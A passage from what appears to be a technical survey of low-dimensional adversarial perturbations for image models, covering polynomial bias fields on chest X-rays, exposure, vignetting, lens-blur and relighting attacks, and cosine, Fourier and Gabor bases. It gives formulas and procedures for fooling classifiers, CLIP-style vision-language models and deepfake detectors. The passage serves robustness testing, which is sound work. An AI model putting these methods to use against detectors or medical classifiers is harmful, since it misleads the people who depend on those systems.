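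The pixel change is x(e^p − 1), so a given p changes bright pixels the most. To keep a white pixel within 8/255 before clipping, p can't exceed ln(1 + 8/255), or about 0.031. If no value in the picture is above 0.5, p can be about twice as large. The same limit on the coefficients therefore produces different pixel changes on different pictures, so the tester has to measure the change for each picture.

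The gradient changes too. For a multiplicative field it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}}=\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_k}\,x'_k\,u_k^i v_k^j,$$

where k runs over the pixels. The additive version lacks the factor x′ₖ. For small p the perturbation is roughly x·p, which means that the patterns in the search are the polynomial terms multiplied by the picture itself. A tester who wants the energy share of a multiplicative family must compute it with those patterns, image by image.

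Multiplication is also more practical because it has a simple effect on image files, which usually store something close to the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2. Multiplying the light by e^p multiplies the stored values by e^(p/2.2), so the logarithm of the stored values still changes by a polynomial of the same degree, with its coefficients divided by 2.2. Adding to the light doesn't change the stored values in such a simple way.

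### Why plain powers make the search hard

Plain powers of u look very much alike. Over the range from −1 to 1, u⁸ and u¹⁰ have a cosine of 0.994: both are almost flat in the middle and rise steeply at the edges. To build a ripple from them, the search has to find large coefficients of opposite sign that nearly cancel. The polynomial

$$T_{10}(u)=512u^{10}-1280u^8+1120u^6-400u^4+50u^2-1$$

oscillates between −1 and 1, but its absolute coefficients add up to 3,363. A tester who limits that sum to ε can therefore make this ripple only ε/3,363 high. A limit on the coefficients of plain powers is thus also a strict limit on roughness, whether or not the tester wanted one.

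Gradient search has a related problem. Moving the coefficients along their gradient, $B^\top g$, moves the image along $BB^\top g$. If the columns of $B$ are orthonormal, this is the part of the pixel gradient that lies inside the subspace. With other columns, the step stretches some directions and shrinks others, by factors equal to the eigenvalues of $B^\top B$. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is about 17 for plain powers at degree 2, which is harmless, but more than 7 million at degree 10. A degree-10 search therefore has 66 coefficients but barely moves along the finer ripples in any reasonable number of steps.

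Legendre polynomials solve this. The first few are

$$P_0=1,\quad P_1=u,\quad P_2=\tfrac12(3u^2-1),\quad P_3=\tfrac12(5u^3-3u).$$

The products $P_i(u)P_j(v)$ with i + j ≤ D describe the same fields as the powers, with the same number of coefficients, but they are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the square. Each has mean square 1/((2i+1)(2j+1)). Multiplying each by √((2i+1)(2j+1)) makes the condition number 1 and the root-mean-square brightness change equal to the length of the coefficient vector. These results are slightly inexact on a finite pixel grid, and a QR decomposition removes the error.

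Chebyshev polynomials, such as $T_{10}$, satisfy $T_n(\cos\theta)=\cos n\theta$. Each one's ripples all have the same height, which suits an ℓ∞ budget. They aren't orthogonal over evenly spaced pixels (the constant and $T_2$ have a cosine of −0.49), but they are much easier to search over than powers.

The rule about absolute coefficients still holds for Chebyshev terms, and for Legendre terms before rescaling, because none of them exceeds 1. It also becomes tighter, or at worst stays the same, because each power is a weighted average of such terms; for instance, u² is half the constant plus half of $T_2$. In Chebyshev terms the worked example reads

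$$p=-1+3u+\tfrac12T_2(u)-uv+\tfrac12T_2(v),$$

and the sum falls from 8 to 6.

A better basis doesn't change what polynomials can represent. Each term still affects the whole picture, so making a dark patch in one place takes many terms. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) uses B-splines instead. The tester sets values at scattered control points, interpolates a smooth multiplicative field between them, and rescales the field to meet a limit on its size. Each control point affects only its neighbourhood, which makes local changes easy. Both methods suit scanner images, and the polynomial version has been tested most fully on chest X-rays.

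### The bias-field attack on chest X-rays

Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, first let every pixel of the logarithmic field change freely. This fooled a ResNet50, but the field looked like noise and nothing like a real scanner fault. They then switched to a degree-10 polynomial with a spline warp:

$$\hat B_k=\sum_{t=D_0}^{D}\;\sum_{l=D_0}^{D-t}a_{t,l}\,T_\theta(x_k)^t\,T_\theta(y_k)^l.$$

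Here $\hat B_k$ is the logarithm of the field at pixel k. The warp $T_\theta$ is a thin-plate spline, which shifts a grid of control points θ and bends the coordinates smoothly between them, as if someone had drawn the polynomial on a rubber sheet and stretched it. The number $D_0$ removes low-order terms. The search maximises

$$J(\hat X+\hat B(a,\theta),y)-\lambda_a\|a\|_1-\lambda_\theta\|\theta-\theta_0\|_1,$$

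where J is the classification loss, $\hat X$ the logarithm of the X-ray and θ₀ the undistorted grid. The first penalty favours few and small coefficients, and the second holds the warp near the identity. The method takes ten gradient-sign steps of 0.06 on both a and θ.

The dataset has 5,863 chest X-rays, labelled normal or pneumonia. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50, a DenseNet121 and a MobileNet on it, which reached accuracies of 88.62%, 87.82% and 88.94% respectively. The main experiment used a 16 × 16 grid of control points, D = 10 and $D_0$ = 1. Five pixel-wise attacks served as baselines: the one-step sign method, two iterative versions of it, the Carlini–Wagner method and a saliency-map method, which selects the most influential pixels. The maximum perturbation for the baselines was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

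| Made on | Tested on | Polynomial field | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 38.69% | 100% |
| ResNet50 | MobileNet | 7.57% | 1.08% |
| ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 14.05% | 0.18% |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 34.49% | 100% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 7.78% | 2.53% |
| DenseNet121 | MobileNet | 5.95% | 1.26% |
| MobileNet | MobileNet | 33.51% | 100% |
| MobileNet | ResNet50 | 20.07% | 0.72% |
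| MobileNet | DenseNet121 | 18.98% | 0.18% |

The polynomial field fooled little more than a third of images on the network it was made for, while four of the five baselines reached 100% on ResNet50. The fifth, the one-step method, reached 67.8% there and did slightly worse than the polynomial on the other two networks. When perturbations were transferred to a different network, the polynomial beat every baseline in all six tests. The success rates differ by multiples of about 0.18 percentage points, which implies around 550 test images. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the best baseline therefore fooled one image and the polynomial about 77.

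Tian and colleagues attribute this transfer to smoothness. In their account, a pixel-wise attack exploits quirks of one network, while a realistic field exposes weaknesses that networks share. They also examined 240 X-rays that fooled the ResNet50 to find which part of each field caused the error. On average, the sensitive regions were at the top and bottom of the image.

There are several reasons to be careful with the transfer result. The sizes of the perturbations were not comparable, to begin with. The baselines had a hard limit of 0.1 per pixel, while the polynomial had only penalties. Ten steps of 0.06 allow a coefficient that starts at zero to reach 0.6, and wherever its term equals 1, that alone multiplies the brightness by e^0.6, or 1.82. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 would move by 0.41, four times the limit on the baselines. (Matching budgets across such different families takes some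 care, but here there was no attempt at it.)

The baselines were also unlikely to transfer well. The Carlini–Wagner method minimises the size of the perturbation, so the perturbed image ends up just across the decision boundary of the attacked network, and another network with a slightly different boundary will usually still classify it correctly. The iterative sign methods should transfer better if they use their whole budget. On X-rays they transferred at 0.54% or less, which is very low for a budget of 0.1 and suggests that the runs may have stopped as soon as they fooled the source network. A random polynomial field of the same strength would have been a useful control. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 7.57% and 14.05% comes from the search and how much from a large change in brightness that would cause any network to misclassify borderline images.

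The perturbation also has far more parameters than the word "polynomial" suggests. A 16 × 16 grid has 256 control points with two coordinates each, so the warp contributes 512 parameters, about ten times as many as the polynomial. However, grid size barely affected the success rate. With all polynomial terms present, success on ResNet50 was 37.97% with a 4 × 4 grid (32 parameters) and 38.34% with a 16 × 16 grid. The warp may have been unnecessary, but Tian and colleagues did not run the attack without it.

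Even the number of polynomial terms is unclear. The paper's formula for the count, (D − D₀ + 1)(D − D₀ + 2)/2, gives 55 terms for $D_0$ = 1. The printed sum has only 45, because both powers start at $D_0$. And the text describes the setting as ignoring the lowest degrees, which would remove only the constant and leave 65. This affects the reading of the ablation, which raised $D_0$ step by step with a 16 × 16 grid on fields made on ResNet50:

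| $D_0$ | Terms in printed sum | Terms by printed formula | Success on ResNet50 | Transfer to MobileNet | Transfer to DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 | 38.34% | 10.81% | 14.42% |
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 36.89% | 11.35% | 13.50% |
| 2 | 28 | 45 | 29.48% | 8.11% | 7.85% |
| 3 | 15 | 36 | 18.81% | 4.15% | 2.19% |

The results suggest that attack success depends mostly on low-order terms, and transfer even more so. However, removing those terms also leaves fewer terms overall, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from that of number. Also, if the code followed the printed sum, every remaining term at $D_0$ = 3 contains x³y³. With the origin at the centre of the picture, such a term is at most 1/64 as strong halfway to a corner as at the corner. The field would then barely affect the lungs, and success would fall for that reason alone.

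The row for $D_0$ = 1 has the same settings as the main experiment, but it reports 36.89% on ResNet50 and 11.35% on MobileNet, against 38.69% and 7.57% in the main experiment. The MobileNet gap of nearly four points is too large to ignore when the transfer rate itself is around 10%.

### Exposure and vignetting

Several later attacks kept the logarithmic polynomial but made it more flexible. *Can You Spot the Chameleon?* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2020) attacks co-salient object detection, in which a model finds the object that a group of pictures has in common. Its exposure field is again a degree-10 polynomial, but the attack can shift the coordinates at which it evaluates the polynomial for each pixel. A penalty on differences between neighbouring shifts keeps the field fairly smooth. On a 224 × 224 picture, the shifts would add 100,352 parameters to the 66 coefficients, so the field is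 not low-dimensional.

The full attack combined the exposure field with pixel-wise noise of up to 16/255, and Gao and colleagues also tried each part alone. They optimised the perturbation on features from an ordinary ResNet50, without using the detectors they meant to fool. These are the percentages of pictures on which three detectors failed, meaning that their outline of the object overlapped the true one by less than half:

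| Detector | Original picture | Exposure only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GICD | 23.5% | 32.3% | 52.6% | 68.9% |
| GCAGC | 18.8% | 20.1% | 38.2% | 51.5% |
| PoolNet | 26.3% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 60.1% |

Exposure alone had a much smaller effect than noise alone on the first three detectors, but the two together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. On a fourth, older detector that compares colour histograms, exposure had the larger effect. It lowered average precision from 0.605 on the original pictures to 0.485, while noise left it almost unchanged at 0.603. The stronger kind of perturbation therefore depends on what the model measures.

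Detectors of computer-generated faces show the same dependence. *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency* (Hou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reused this exposure model, optimised it on a ResNet detector and tested it on others. On three detectors that work from pixels, exposure alone transferred at 26.8%, 35.3% and 36.6%, and noise alone at 22.5%, 38.6% and 32.4%. On two detectors that work from frequencies, exposure reached 11.4% and 14.2%, about three times the 3.2% and 4.8% for noise. Hou and colleagues point out that some face generators rarely produce very bright or very dark regions, and detectors may rely on that. Changing the exposure hides this clue, so the result is weak evidence of how a general image classifier would respond.

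Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee transfer, either. In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) also found that setting a separate exposure value for every pixel produced what looked like noise, here on photographs of the retina. Instead of using polynomials, they blended several brighter and darker copies of the picture in a Laplacian pyramid, which splits an image into layers from coarse to fine. The blended pictures looked natural, but the perturbations did not transfer well between networks. To improve transfer, they had to filter each neighbourhood as well as reweight it, which added parameters and lowered the image quality. This counts against smoothness as the reason the X-ray fields transferred.

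The effect of adding parameters is clearest for vignetting, the darkening of a photograph towards its corners. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, multiplied each picture by the product of three factors from a physical camera model. The most important is

$$A=\frac{1}{\big(1+(R/f)^2\big)^2},$$

where R is the distance from the centre and f the focal length. The others are 1 − αR, for a loss of light that grows with distance, and a term for the tilt of the camera, which has two angles. With f and α, that makes four parameters in all.

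Natural vignetting is nearly a quadratic field in the logarithm. For small R/f,

$$\log A\approx-\frac{2}{f^2}(u^2+v^2),$$

so the six-term polynomial already contains it, with equal negative coefficients on u² and v². At R/f = 0.5 the exact factor is 0.64 and the approximation gives 0.61.

*AVA* tested four networks on the development images from a 2017 adversarial attack contest. The first version of the attack had four parameters, and its white-box success rate was between 9.4% and 20.7%. The second version replaced 1 − αR with a separate value for every pixel, and used a penalty to keep the central region close to the physical formula. Its success rate was between 96.8% and 99.2%. But the second version has as many free parameters as a single-channel pixel-wise attack, so its success isn't evidence that natural vignetting defeats these networks.

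The same experiments show how much a transfer comparison depends on the baseline. For perturbations made on ResNet50, the four-parameter attack transferred at 3.3–4.1% and the free version at 20.3–24.0%. The four-parameter attack transferred better than the Carlini–Wagner method (0.1–0.8%) but worse than an iterative sign method with momentum (12.8–16.5%), which reuses part of its previous step.

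These five exposure, bias-field and vignetting studies all found that smooth fields can fool networks. They share an author, Qing Guo, and several methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

### Zernike polynomials and lens blur

Polynomials can describe the flaws of a lens as well as a pattern of brightness. A perfect lens turns light from a distant point into a smooth wave that converges on one spot. Flaws in the lens distort this wave, so the spot spreads into a blur. Zernike polynomials describe the distortion. They are orthogonal over a disc, the shape of the lens opening, and individual terms correspond to named optical faults such as defocus, astigmatism and coma, which gives points of light a comet-like tail.

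Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, built a benchmark called OpticsBench from these terms. Leaving out scale factors, they compute the blur kernel h, the image of a single point, as

$$h=\Big|\mathcal F\big\{\mathrm{Circ}\cdot e^{-2\pi i\sum_k A_kZ_k}\big\}\Big|^2,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is a Fourier transform, Circ equals 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside, $Z_k$ is a Zernike polynomial and $A_k$ its coefficient in wavelengths of light. They then convolve the picture with h, one colour channel at a time.

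Like other kinds of blur, this family doesn't have the form δ = Bc. Defocus, astigmatism and spherical aberration are symmetric about the centre of the lens, and for a symmetric term on its own, the coefficients A and −A give exactly the same kernel. The gradient at zero is therefore zero, and a gradient search that starts from a perfect lens never moves along those terms, so the search needs a random starting point.

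OpticsBench avoids the issue by not searching. It uses eight Zernike terms one at a time, at five levels of severity, and groups them in pairs into four kinds of blur. Müller and colleagues adjusted the coefficients until each kernel matched the overall blurring strength of the disc-shaped kernel in an older benchmark. Readers can therefore compare blur shapes at similar strength, which the exposure studies don't allow.

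Müller and colleagues tested 70 networks on ImageNet. At the highest severity of astigmatism, a standard ResNet50 lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy. A ResNet50 trained with DeepAugment, which distorts the training pictures in many ways, still lost 52. The ranking of the networks changed with the type of blur, so a network that does well on disc-shaped blur may still do badly on blur from a cheap lens. Müller and colleagues note that real lenses would usually blur a whole picture less than the severe settings do, although small objects in a large picture can be blurred that much.

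They also trained networks on images blurred with these kernels. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt50 by 21.7 points on OpticsBench and by 6.8 points on a set of 19 common corruptions, but it did not improve accuracy against an ℓ2 pixel-wise attack. The kernels were the same for every model, so these figures measure typical performance under a given fault and do not measure performance under the worst combination of coefficients.

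### Relighting with a handful of parameters

More recent work feeds the few parameters to a neural network that changes the lighting. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use such a network in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* to protect photographs from face-swapping software. They describe the light with the first nine spherical harmonics, which are polynomials of degree at most two in direction (one constant, three linear and five quadratic). Brightness therefore depends on which way each part of the face points, not on its position in the picture. They fix two coefficients to avoid poor lighting and search over the other seven, penalizing any that leave the range typical of the training data.

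The search makes the picture's features in eight face-recognition networks as unlike the original's as possible. The test is whether a face-swapping model that the search never used still carries the person's identity over. An attack succeeds if, among 1,000 people, the original person is no longer the closest match to the swapped face. For a model called MegaGAN the success rates were:

| Change to the photograph | Success rate |
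|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Relighting, seven coefficients | 53.6% |
| Noise, limit 0.02 | 44.4% |
| Noise, limit 0.05 | 62.8% |
| Relighting plus noise, limit 0.02 | 79.6% |

The seven coefficients did better than noise with the smaller limit but worse than noise with the larger one. Lyu and colleagues averaged each gradient over its neighbourhood, most strongly in textured areas, so the noise was not purely pixel-wise. Without this averaging, relighting and noise together succeeded only 16.3% of the time, well below relighting alone. They suggest that the rougher search space traps the optimiser in poor solutions. The full attack is also sometimes visible. When 72 people rated how noticeable the artefacts were on a scale from 1 to 5, 34.5% of the ratings for attacked pictures were 4 or 5, against 7.4% for originals.

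Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, applied a similar idea to vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. Their Illumination Transformation Attack places three lights in the picture, each with a position $(x_i,y_i)$, an intensity $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$:

$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}I_i\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\Big).$$

That makes 12 parameters. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then redraws the photograph under this lighting. The attack cannot get gradients through that process, so it uses an evolution strategy that tries 20 lighting set-ups per round and moves towards the better ones. A full run of 200 rounds requires 4,000 relit pictures per photograph.

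On 300 photographs of everyday objects, the accuracy of four models in the CLIP family, which match pictures to written labels, fell as follows:

| Model | Original | Random lights | Optimised lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

The relit pictures also misled models that describe images and answer questions about them, although the search used only CLIP models. Accuracy fell from 68% to 48% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 45% to 19% for OpenFlamingo. All of these models predate 2025.

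The random-lights column is a control that the X-ray study lacked. For OpenCLIP, random lighting accounts for 26 of the 51 points lost, so about half of the loss occurs without any search. Some of that half may not come from the lighting, because the diffusion model redraws the entire picture and can alter an object, and no test had it redraw the picture under the original light. On a four-point scale of naturalness, GPT-4o gave the originals 3.65, the randomly lit OpenCLIP pictures 2.56 and the optimised ones 2.11. A tester who uses a generative relighter should also test pictures redrawn under the original light, and should have people confirm that the object is still recognisable.

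The attack succeeded most often with two lights, although the main experiments used three. Three lights can produce almost any perturbation that two can, since the third can be faint and narrow. Three lights probably did worse because the search was too short for 12 parameters or because the penalty for placing lights close together hindered the search.

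## Building Fourier, cosine and noise-function perturbations

Polynomial fields become unwieldy when a tester wants fine detail. A polynomial would have to go up to about degree 38 in each colour channel to match the 2,352 coefficients of the low-frequency block that Guo and colleagues used. Cosine waves scale more easily because the same construction covers everything from a single brightness shift to a separate change for every pixel, and a fast, exact transform converts between coefficients and pixels.

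### The cosine transform and the low-frequency block

Take one colour channel of a picture with n × n pixels, and number the rows a and the columns b from 0. The two-dimensional discrete cosine transform turns the pixel changes $\delta_{ab}$ into n² coefficients:

$$c_{jk}=\alpha_j\alpha_k\sum_{a=0}^{n-1}\sum_{b=0}^{n-1}\delta_{ab}\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{n}\big(a+\tfrac12\big)j\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{n}\big(b+\tfrac12\big)k\Big].$$

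The factor $\alpha_0$ is √(1/n), and every other $\alpha_j$ is √(2/n). The inverse transform adds the waves back together:

$$\delta_{ab}=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\alpha_j\alpha_k\,c_{jk}\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{n}\big(a+\tfrac12\big)j\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{n}\big(b+\tfrac12\big)k\Big].$$

A wave with index j makes j half-waves down the image, so its wavelength is 2n/j pixels. The wave with index 0 is constant, so changing only $c_{00}$ shifts the brightness of the whole channel. These waves are orthonormal on the pixel grid, so the coefficients and the perturbation have the same ℓ2 norm.

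For the low-frequency block, Guo and colleagues keep the top-left corner of the coefficient grid, where j and k are both below rn, and set everything else to zero. This leaves 3(rn)² coefficients across the three colour channels. (They write 3(rd)², where d is the side length of the picture, 224, rather than the number of pixel values.) At r = 1/8, the highest index is 27, which gives a wavelength of about 17 pixels, so the block still allows light and dark stripes about 8 pixels wide. A tester who wants nothing finer than a change in lighting needs a much smaller block. At r = 1/32, the shortest wavelength is about 75 pixels.

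The printed formula numbers the kept coefficients from 1, but the transform's indices start at 0. A tester who copies the formula literally will omit the uniform brightness shift and every wave that varies only across or only down the image.

To draw a random perturbation of ℓ2 size ρ from the block:

1. Draw (rn)² numbers from a standard normal distribution for each colour channel.
2. Scale the whole set so that its length is ρ.
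3. Place each channel's numbers in the top-left corner of an n × n grid of zeros, and apply the inverse transform.
4. Add the result to the picture, clip to the valid pixel range, and measure the size again, because clipping may have reduced it.

To keep every pixel change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it is safer to scale all the coefficients down by the same factor than to clip the changes that exceed ε. Clipping flattens the peaks, which adds high frequencies outside the chosen block. The scaling factor is ε divided by the largest pixel change.

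To optimise inside the block, the tester needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients. Each pixel change is a weighted sum of coefficients, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_{jk}}=\sum_{a,b}g_{ab}\,\frac{\partial\delta_{ab}}{\partial c_{jk}}=\alpha_j\alpha_k\sum_{a,b}g_{ab}\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{n}\big(a+\tfrac12\big)j\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{n}\big(b+\tfrac12\big)k\Big],$$

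where $g_{ab}$ is the pixel gradient. The right-hand side is just the cosine transform of g. So each step consists of transforming the pixel gradient, dropping the high frequencies, moving the coefficients along what is left and applying the inverse transform. In pixels, the step follows a blurred version of the gradient. Because the waves are orthonormal, the search has none of the stretching that slows it down with plain powers.

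Like clipping, the usual sign step in pixel space takes the perturbation out of the block, because the sign of a smooth gradient jumps wherever the gradient crosses zero. Taking the sign of the coefficient gradient avoids this, but it changes every wave's coefficient by the same amount, regardless of how much that wave affects the loss.

### Single Fourier waves

Sometimes a tester wants one wave at a time, for instance to map a model's errors by frequency. The usual choice is a Fourier basis pattern, which is a set of parallel stripes:

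$$U(a,b)=\frac{\sqrt2}{n}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi(ia+jb)}{n}+\varphi\Big).$$

Here i and j are whole numbers of cycles down and across the picture, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. The factor √2/n gives the pattern an ℓ2 norm of 1 (a few special frequencies, such as i = j = 0, need a different factor). In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) define such a pattern as a real-valued matrix with norm 1 and at most two non-zero entries in its Fourier transform. There are two because the transform of a real-valued picture pairs each frequency with its mirror image. They multiply the pattern by the chosen norm and a random sign, and perturb each colour channel independently.

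That definition leaves φ open. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) fixes it by adding the two mirrored frequencies with set weights, which leaves only the whole numbers i and j to search over. Covering every wave at one frequency requires two coefficients per channel, one for a cosine and one for a sine. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024) uses a frequency and an angle instead of i and j. This is convenient, but a wave at an arbitrary angle usually doesn't complete a whole number of cycles across the image, so its energy spreads over neighbouring frequencies.

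Tsuzuku and Sato also explain why convolutional networks might be sensitive to such waves. A convolution applies the same small filter everywhere in the picture. If the filter wraps round at the edges, it changes only a wave's strength and position. In a stack of such layers with nothing nonlinear in between, some single wave, with the right mix of colours, is therefore amplified at least as much as any other input. Layers that shrink the picture make certain frequencies indistinguishable, so the most amplified input can then be a mixture of those frequencies. Real networks are nonlinear and mostly don't wrap round, so the argument gives a reason to try these patterns but doesn't show that they will work.

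Cosine waves are a better choice than Fourier waves for lighting. The Fourier transform treats the left edge of the picture as if it were joined to the right edge, so a steady brightening from left to right contains a sudden jump. The cosine transform in effect reflects the picture at each edge, which removes the jump. The lowest cosine wave captures 98.6% of this brightness ramp's squared length, compared with 61% for the lowest Fourier frequency.

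Cosine functions are less suited to slanted stripes. A product of two cosines equals the sum of two plane waves that lean in opposite directions, so a single coefficient gives a chequered pattern. It takes several coefficients to cancel one of the directions.

### Whole-image or block-wise coefficients

Each wave in the low-frequency block covers the entire picture. The alternative is to cut the picture into small squares and transform each one separately, as JPEG compression does. Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdvSplat* to attack models that reconstruct a 3D scene from a few photographs. They split each photograph into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and changed only the top-left 3 × 3 of each square's 64 coefficients. They did this to get finer spatial control, since each coefficient then affects only 64 pixels in its channel.

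On a 224 × 224 colour picture, this choice gives 28 × 28 × 9 × 3 = 21,168 coefficients. That is nine times as many as the whole-image block at r = 1/8, and only about seven times fewer than the full picture has. By the earlier formula, this reduction can improve the gradient estimate by a factor of at most √(64/9), or about 2.7, and only if the subspace contains the whole gradient.

Block-wise perturbations also aren't smooth. Neighbouring blocks don't have to match where they meet, so the perturbation can jump every 8 pixels. This is clearest when only one coefficient is kept per block. The perturbation then has 2,352 coefficients, as many as the whole-image block at r = 1/8, but it consists of flat tiles with hard edges.

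Qiao and colleagues compared searching over their cosine coefficients with searching over all pixels, using the same number of samples and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Averaged over three reconstruction models and two datasets, the final loss was higher with the cosine coefficients, whether or not the search estimated gradients. The comparison supports searching fewer dimensions, but it doesn't separate the effect of the blocks from that of the low frequencies. The natural control would have been a whole-image block with r = 3/8, which has the same number of coefficients.

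### Cosines and polynomials with the same number of coefficients

A degree-10 polynomial field has 66 coefficients per channel and an 8 × 8 cosine block has 64, so the two families are almost directly comparable. The table gives the share of each pattern's squared length that each family can reproduce.

| Pattern | Degree-10 polynomials (66) | 8 × 8 cosine block (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ramp from left to right | 100% | 99.97% |
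| Seven half-waves across | 82% | 100% |
| Seven half-waves across and seven down | 6% | 100% |
| Legendre term of degree 10 across | 10 of its 10 ripples: 100% | 10% |

Polynomials and cosines can both produce broad changes in lighting, so the choice between them hardly matters for those. They differ in their finest patterns, partly because their index sets have different shapes. The polynomials use a triangle of indices, i + j ≤ 10, while the cosine block is a square. A triangular cosine block with j + k ≤ 10 also has 66 waves, and it reproduces 61% of the last pattern, compared with 10% for the square block.

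The rest comes from the edges of the picture, where every cosine wave is level, so the block can't reproduce a ramp exactly. Its closest match captures almost all of the ramp's squared length but still falls about 5% short at the left and right edges. Polynomials don't have to be level there, and their ripples get narrower and taller towards the edges.

Because of this, if the tester draws independent coefficients for orthonormal Legendre terms up to degree 10, the field is typically about ten times as strong in the corners as in the centre. For the 8 × 8 cosine block, the ratio is about two. After scaling to an ℓ∞ budget, a random polynomial field is therefore concentrated in the corners and barely changes the middle, where the object usually is. Cosines are the safer choice for tests that rely on random draws, whereas a search can correct for the imbalance by choosing other coefficients.

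Like polynomials, cosines extend across the whole image, but their resolution is roughly the same everywhere. Polynomials can represent narrow features more easily near an edge than in the centre.

Polynomials suit a tester who wants a few coefficients with a clear meaning, such as tilt or vignetting. Cosines are a better choice for a few dozen coefficients or more, or when the tester wants to vary m. Enlarging the cosine block keeps all the earlier waves, and at r = 1 the block can represent every pixel-wise perturbation.

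### Gabor frames, which are structured but not low-dimensional

A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a window that fades to zero, so it has both a frequency and a position. Shifting the window over the picture and changing the frequency gives a collection of these functions. If the collection can reproduce any picture, it is a frame. A frame with more functions than the picture has pixels is overcomplete, so different sets of coefficients can give the same picture.

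Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, use a Gabor frame to decide which perturbations count as small. Let Ψ be the matrix that computes the frame coefficients Ψδ of a perturbation. They allow every δ that satisfies

$$\delta^\top M\delta\le\varepsilon^2,\qquad M=\Psi^*D\,\Psi,$$

where Ψ* is the conjugate transpose and D is a diagonal matrix of weights. Each weight is roughly the inverse of a frame function's average overlap with the others, so functions that largely duplicate one another count for less. The allowed set is an ellipsoid: it permits larger changes in some directions than in others.

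The attack raises the loss in steps that take account of this shape:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\gamma\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}.$$

(The real part of M replaces M here if M is complex.) If the new δ lies outside the ellipsoid, the attack replaces it with the nearest point inside,

$$(I+2\lambda M)^{-1}\delta.$$

A bisection search finds the λ > 0 that places the result on the boundary. Along a direction in which M has eigenvalue μ, the projection divides the perturbation by 1 + 2λμ, so the most heavily penalised directions shrink most. For example, if the eigenvalues are 1 and 4 and ε = 1, the point (1, 1) moves to about (0.69, 0.36). An ordinary ℓ2 projection would shrink both coordinates by the same factor.

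The attack still searches over every pixel value, so the search dimension is not reduced. The frame can reproduce any perturbation, and with the published settings it has 448 × 448 coefficients for each 224 × 224 channel, or four per pixel. The perturbations get their structure entirely from the shape of the allowed set, so the arguments about needing fewer queries don't apply.

Kouni and colleagues tested transfer between ImageNet models and between CIFAR-100 models (small photographs in 100 classes), with ordinary and defended models in separate groups. One baseline was AutoAttack, which is pixel-wise, and the other was a version of projected gradient descent that works on Fourier frequencies. The baselines had ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. Average success on models other than the one attacked was:

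| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| Fourier gradient attack | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |

On the attacked model itself, the Gabor attack and AutoAttack did almost equally well, and both came close to 100% on ordinary models.

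The differences in transfer are large but hard to interpret. Kouni and colleagues matched the attacks by the volume of the allowed sets rather than by a norm. An ellipsoid can have the same volume as the baselines' set and still extend much further in some directions, and it puts no limit on any single pixel. AutoAttack is also a weak baseline for transfer, because it isn't designed to push a perturbation further once the attacked model has failed.

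The Gabor attack also responds oddly to the perturbation budget. When Kouni and colleagues doubled the budget, AutoAttack's transfer between ordinary ImageNet models rose from 33.6% to 44.0%, as expected. The Gabor attack's transfer rose only from 74.5% to 75.4%, and on defended CIFAR-100 models it fell slightly, from 85.1% to 83.8%. Either the attack was already close to its ceiling, or something other than the nominal budget limits it.

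They attribute the transfer to the frame's match with localised, oriented patterns in natural images. The settings make this explanation doubtful. With 224 pixels per side, a frequency spacing of 112 allows only two frequencies along each axis, one flat and the other alternating from pixel to pixel. The window, as printed, is also as wide as the image. These settings don't give a rich set of localised waves, so the effect may come from the unequal penalties on different frequencies. A control with a plain frequency-weighted ellipsoid and no frame would help to decide between the two explanations.

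### Perlin and Gabor noise functions

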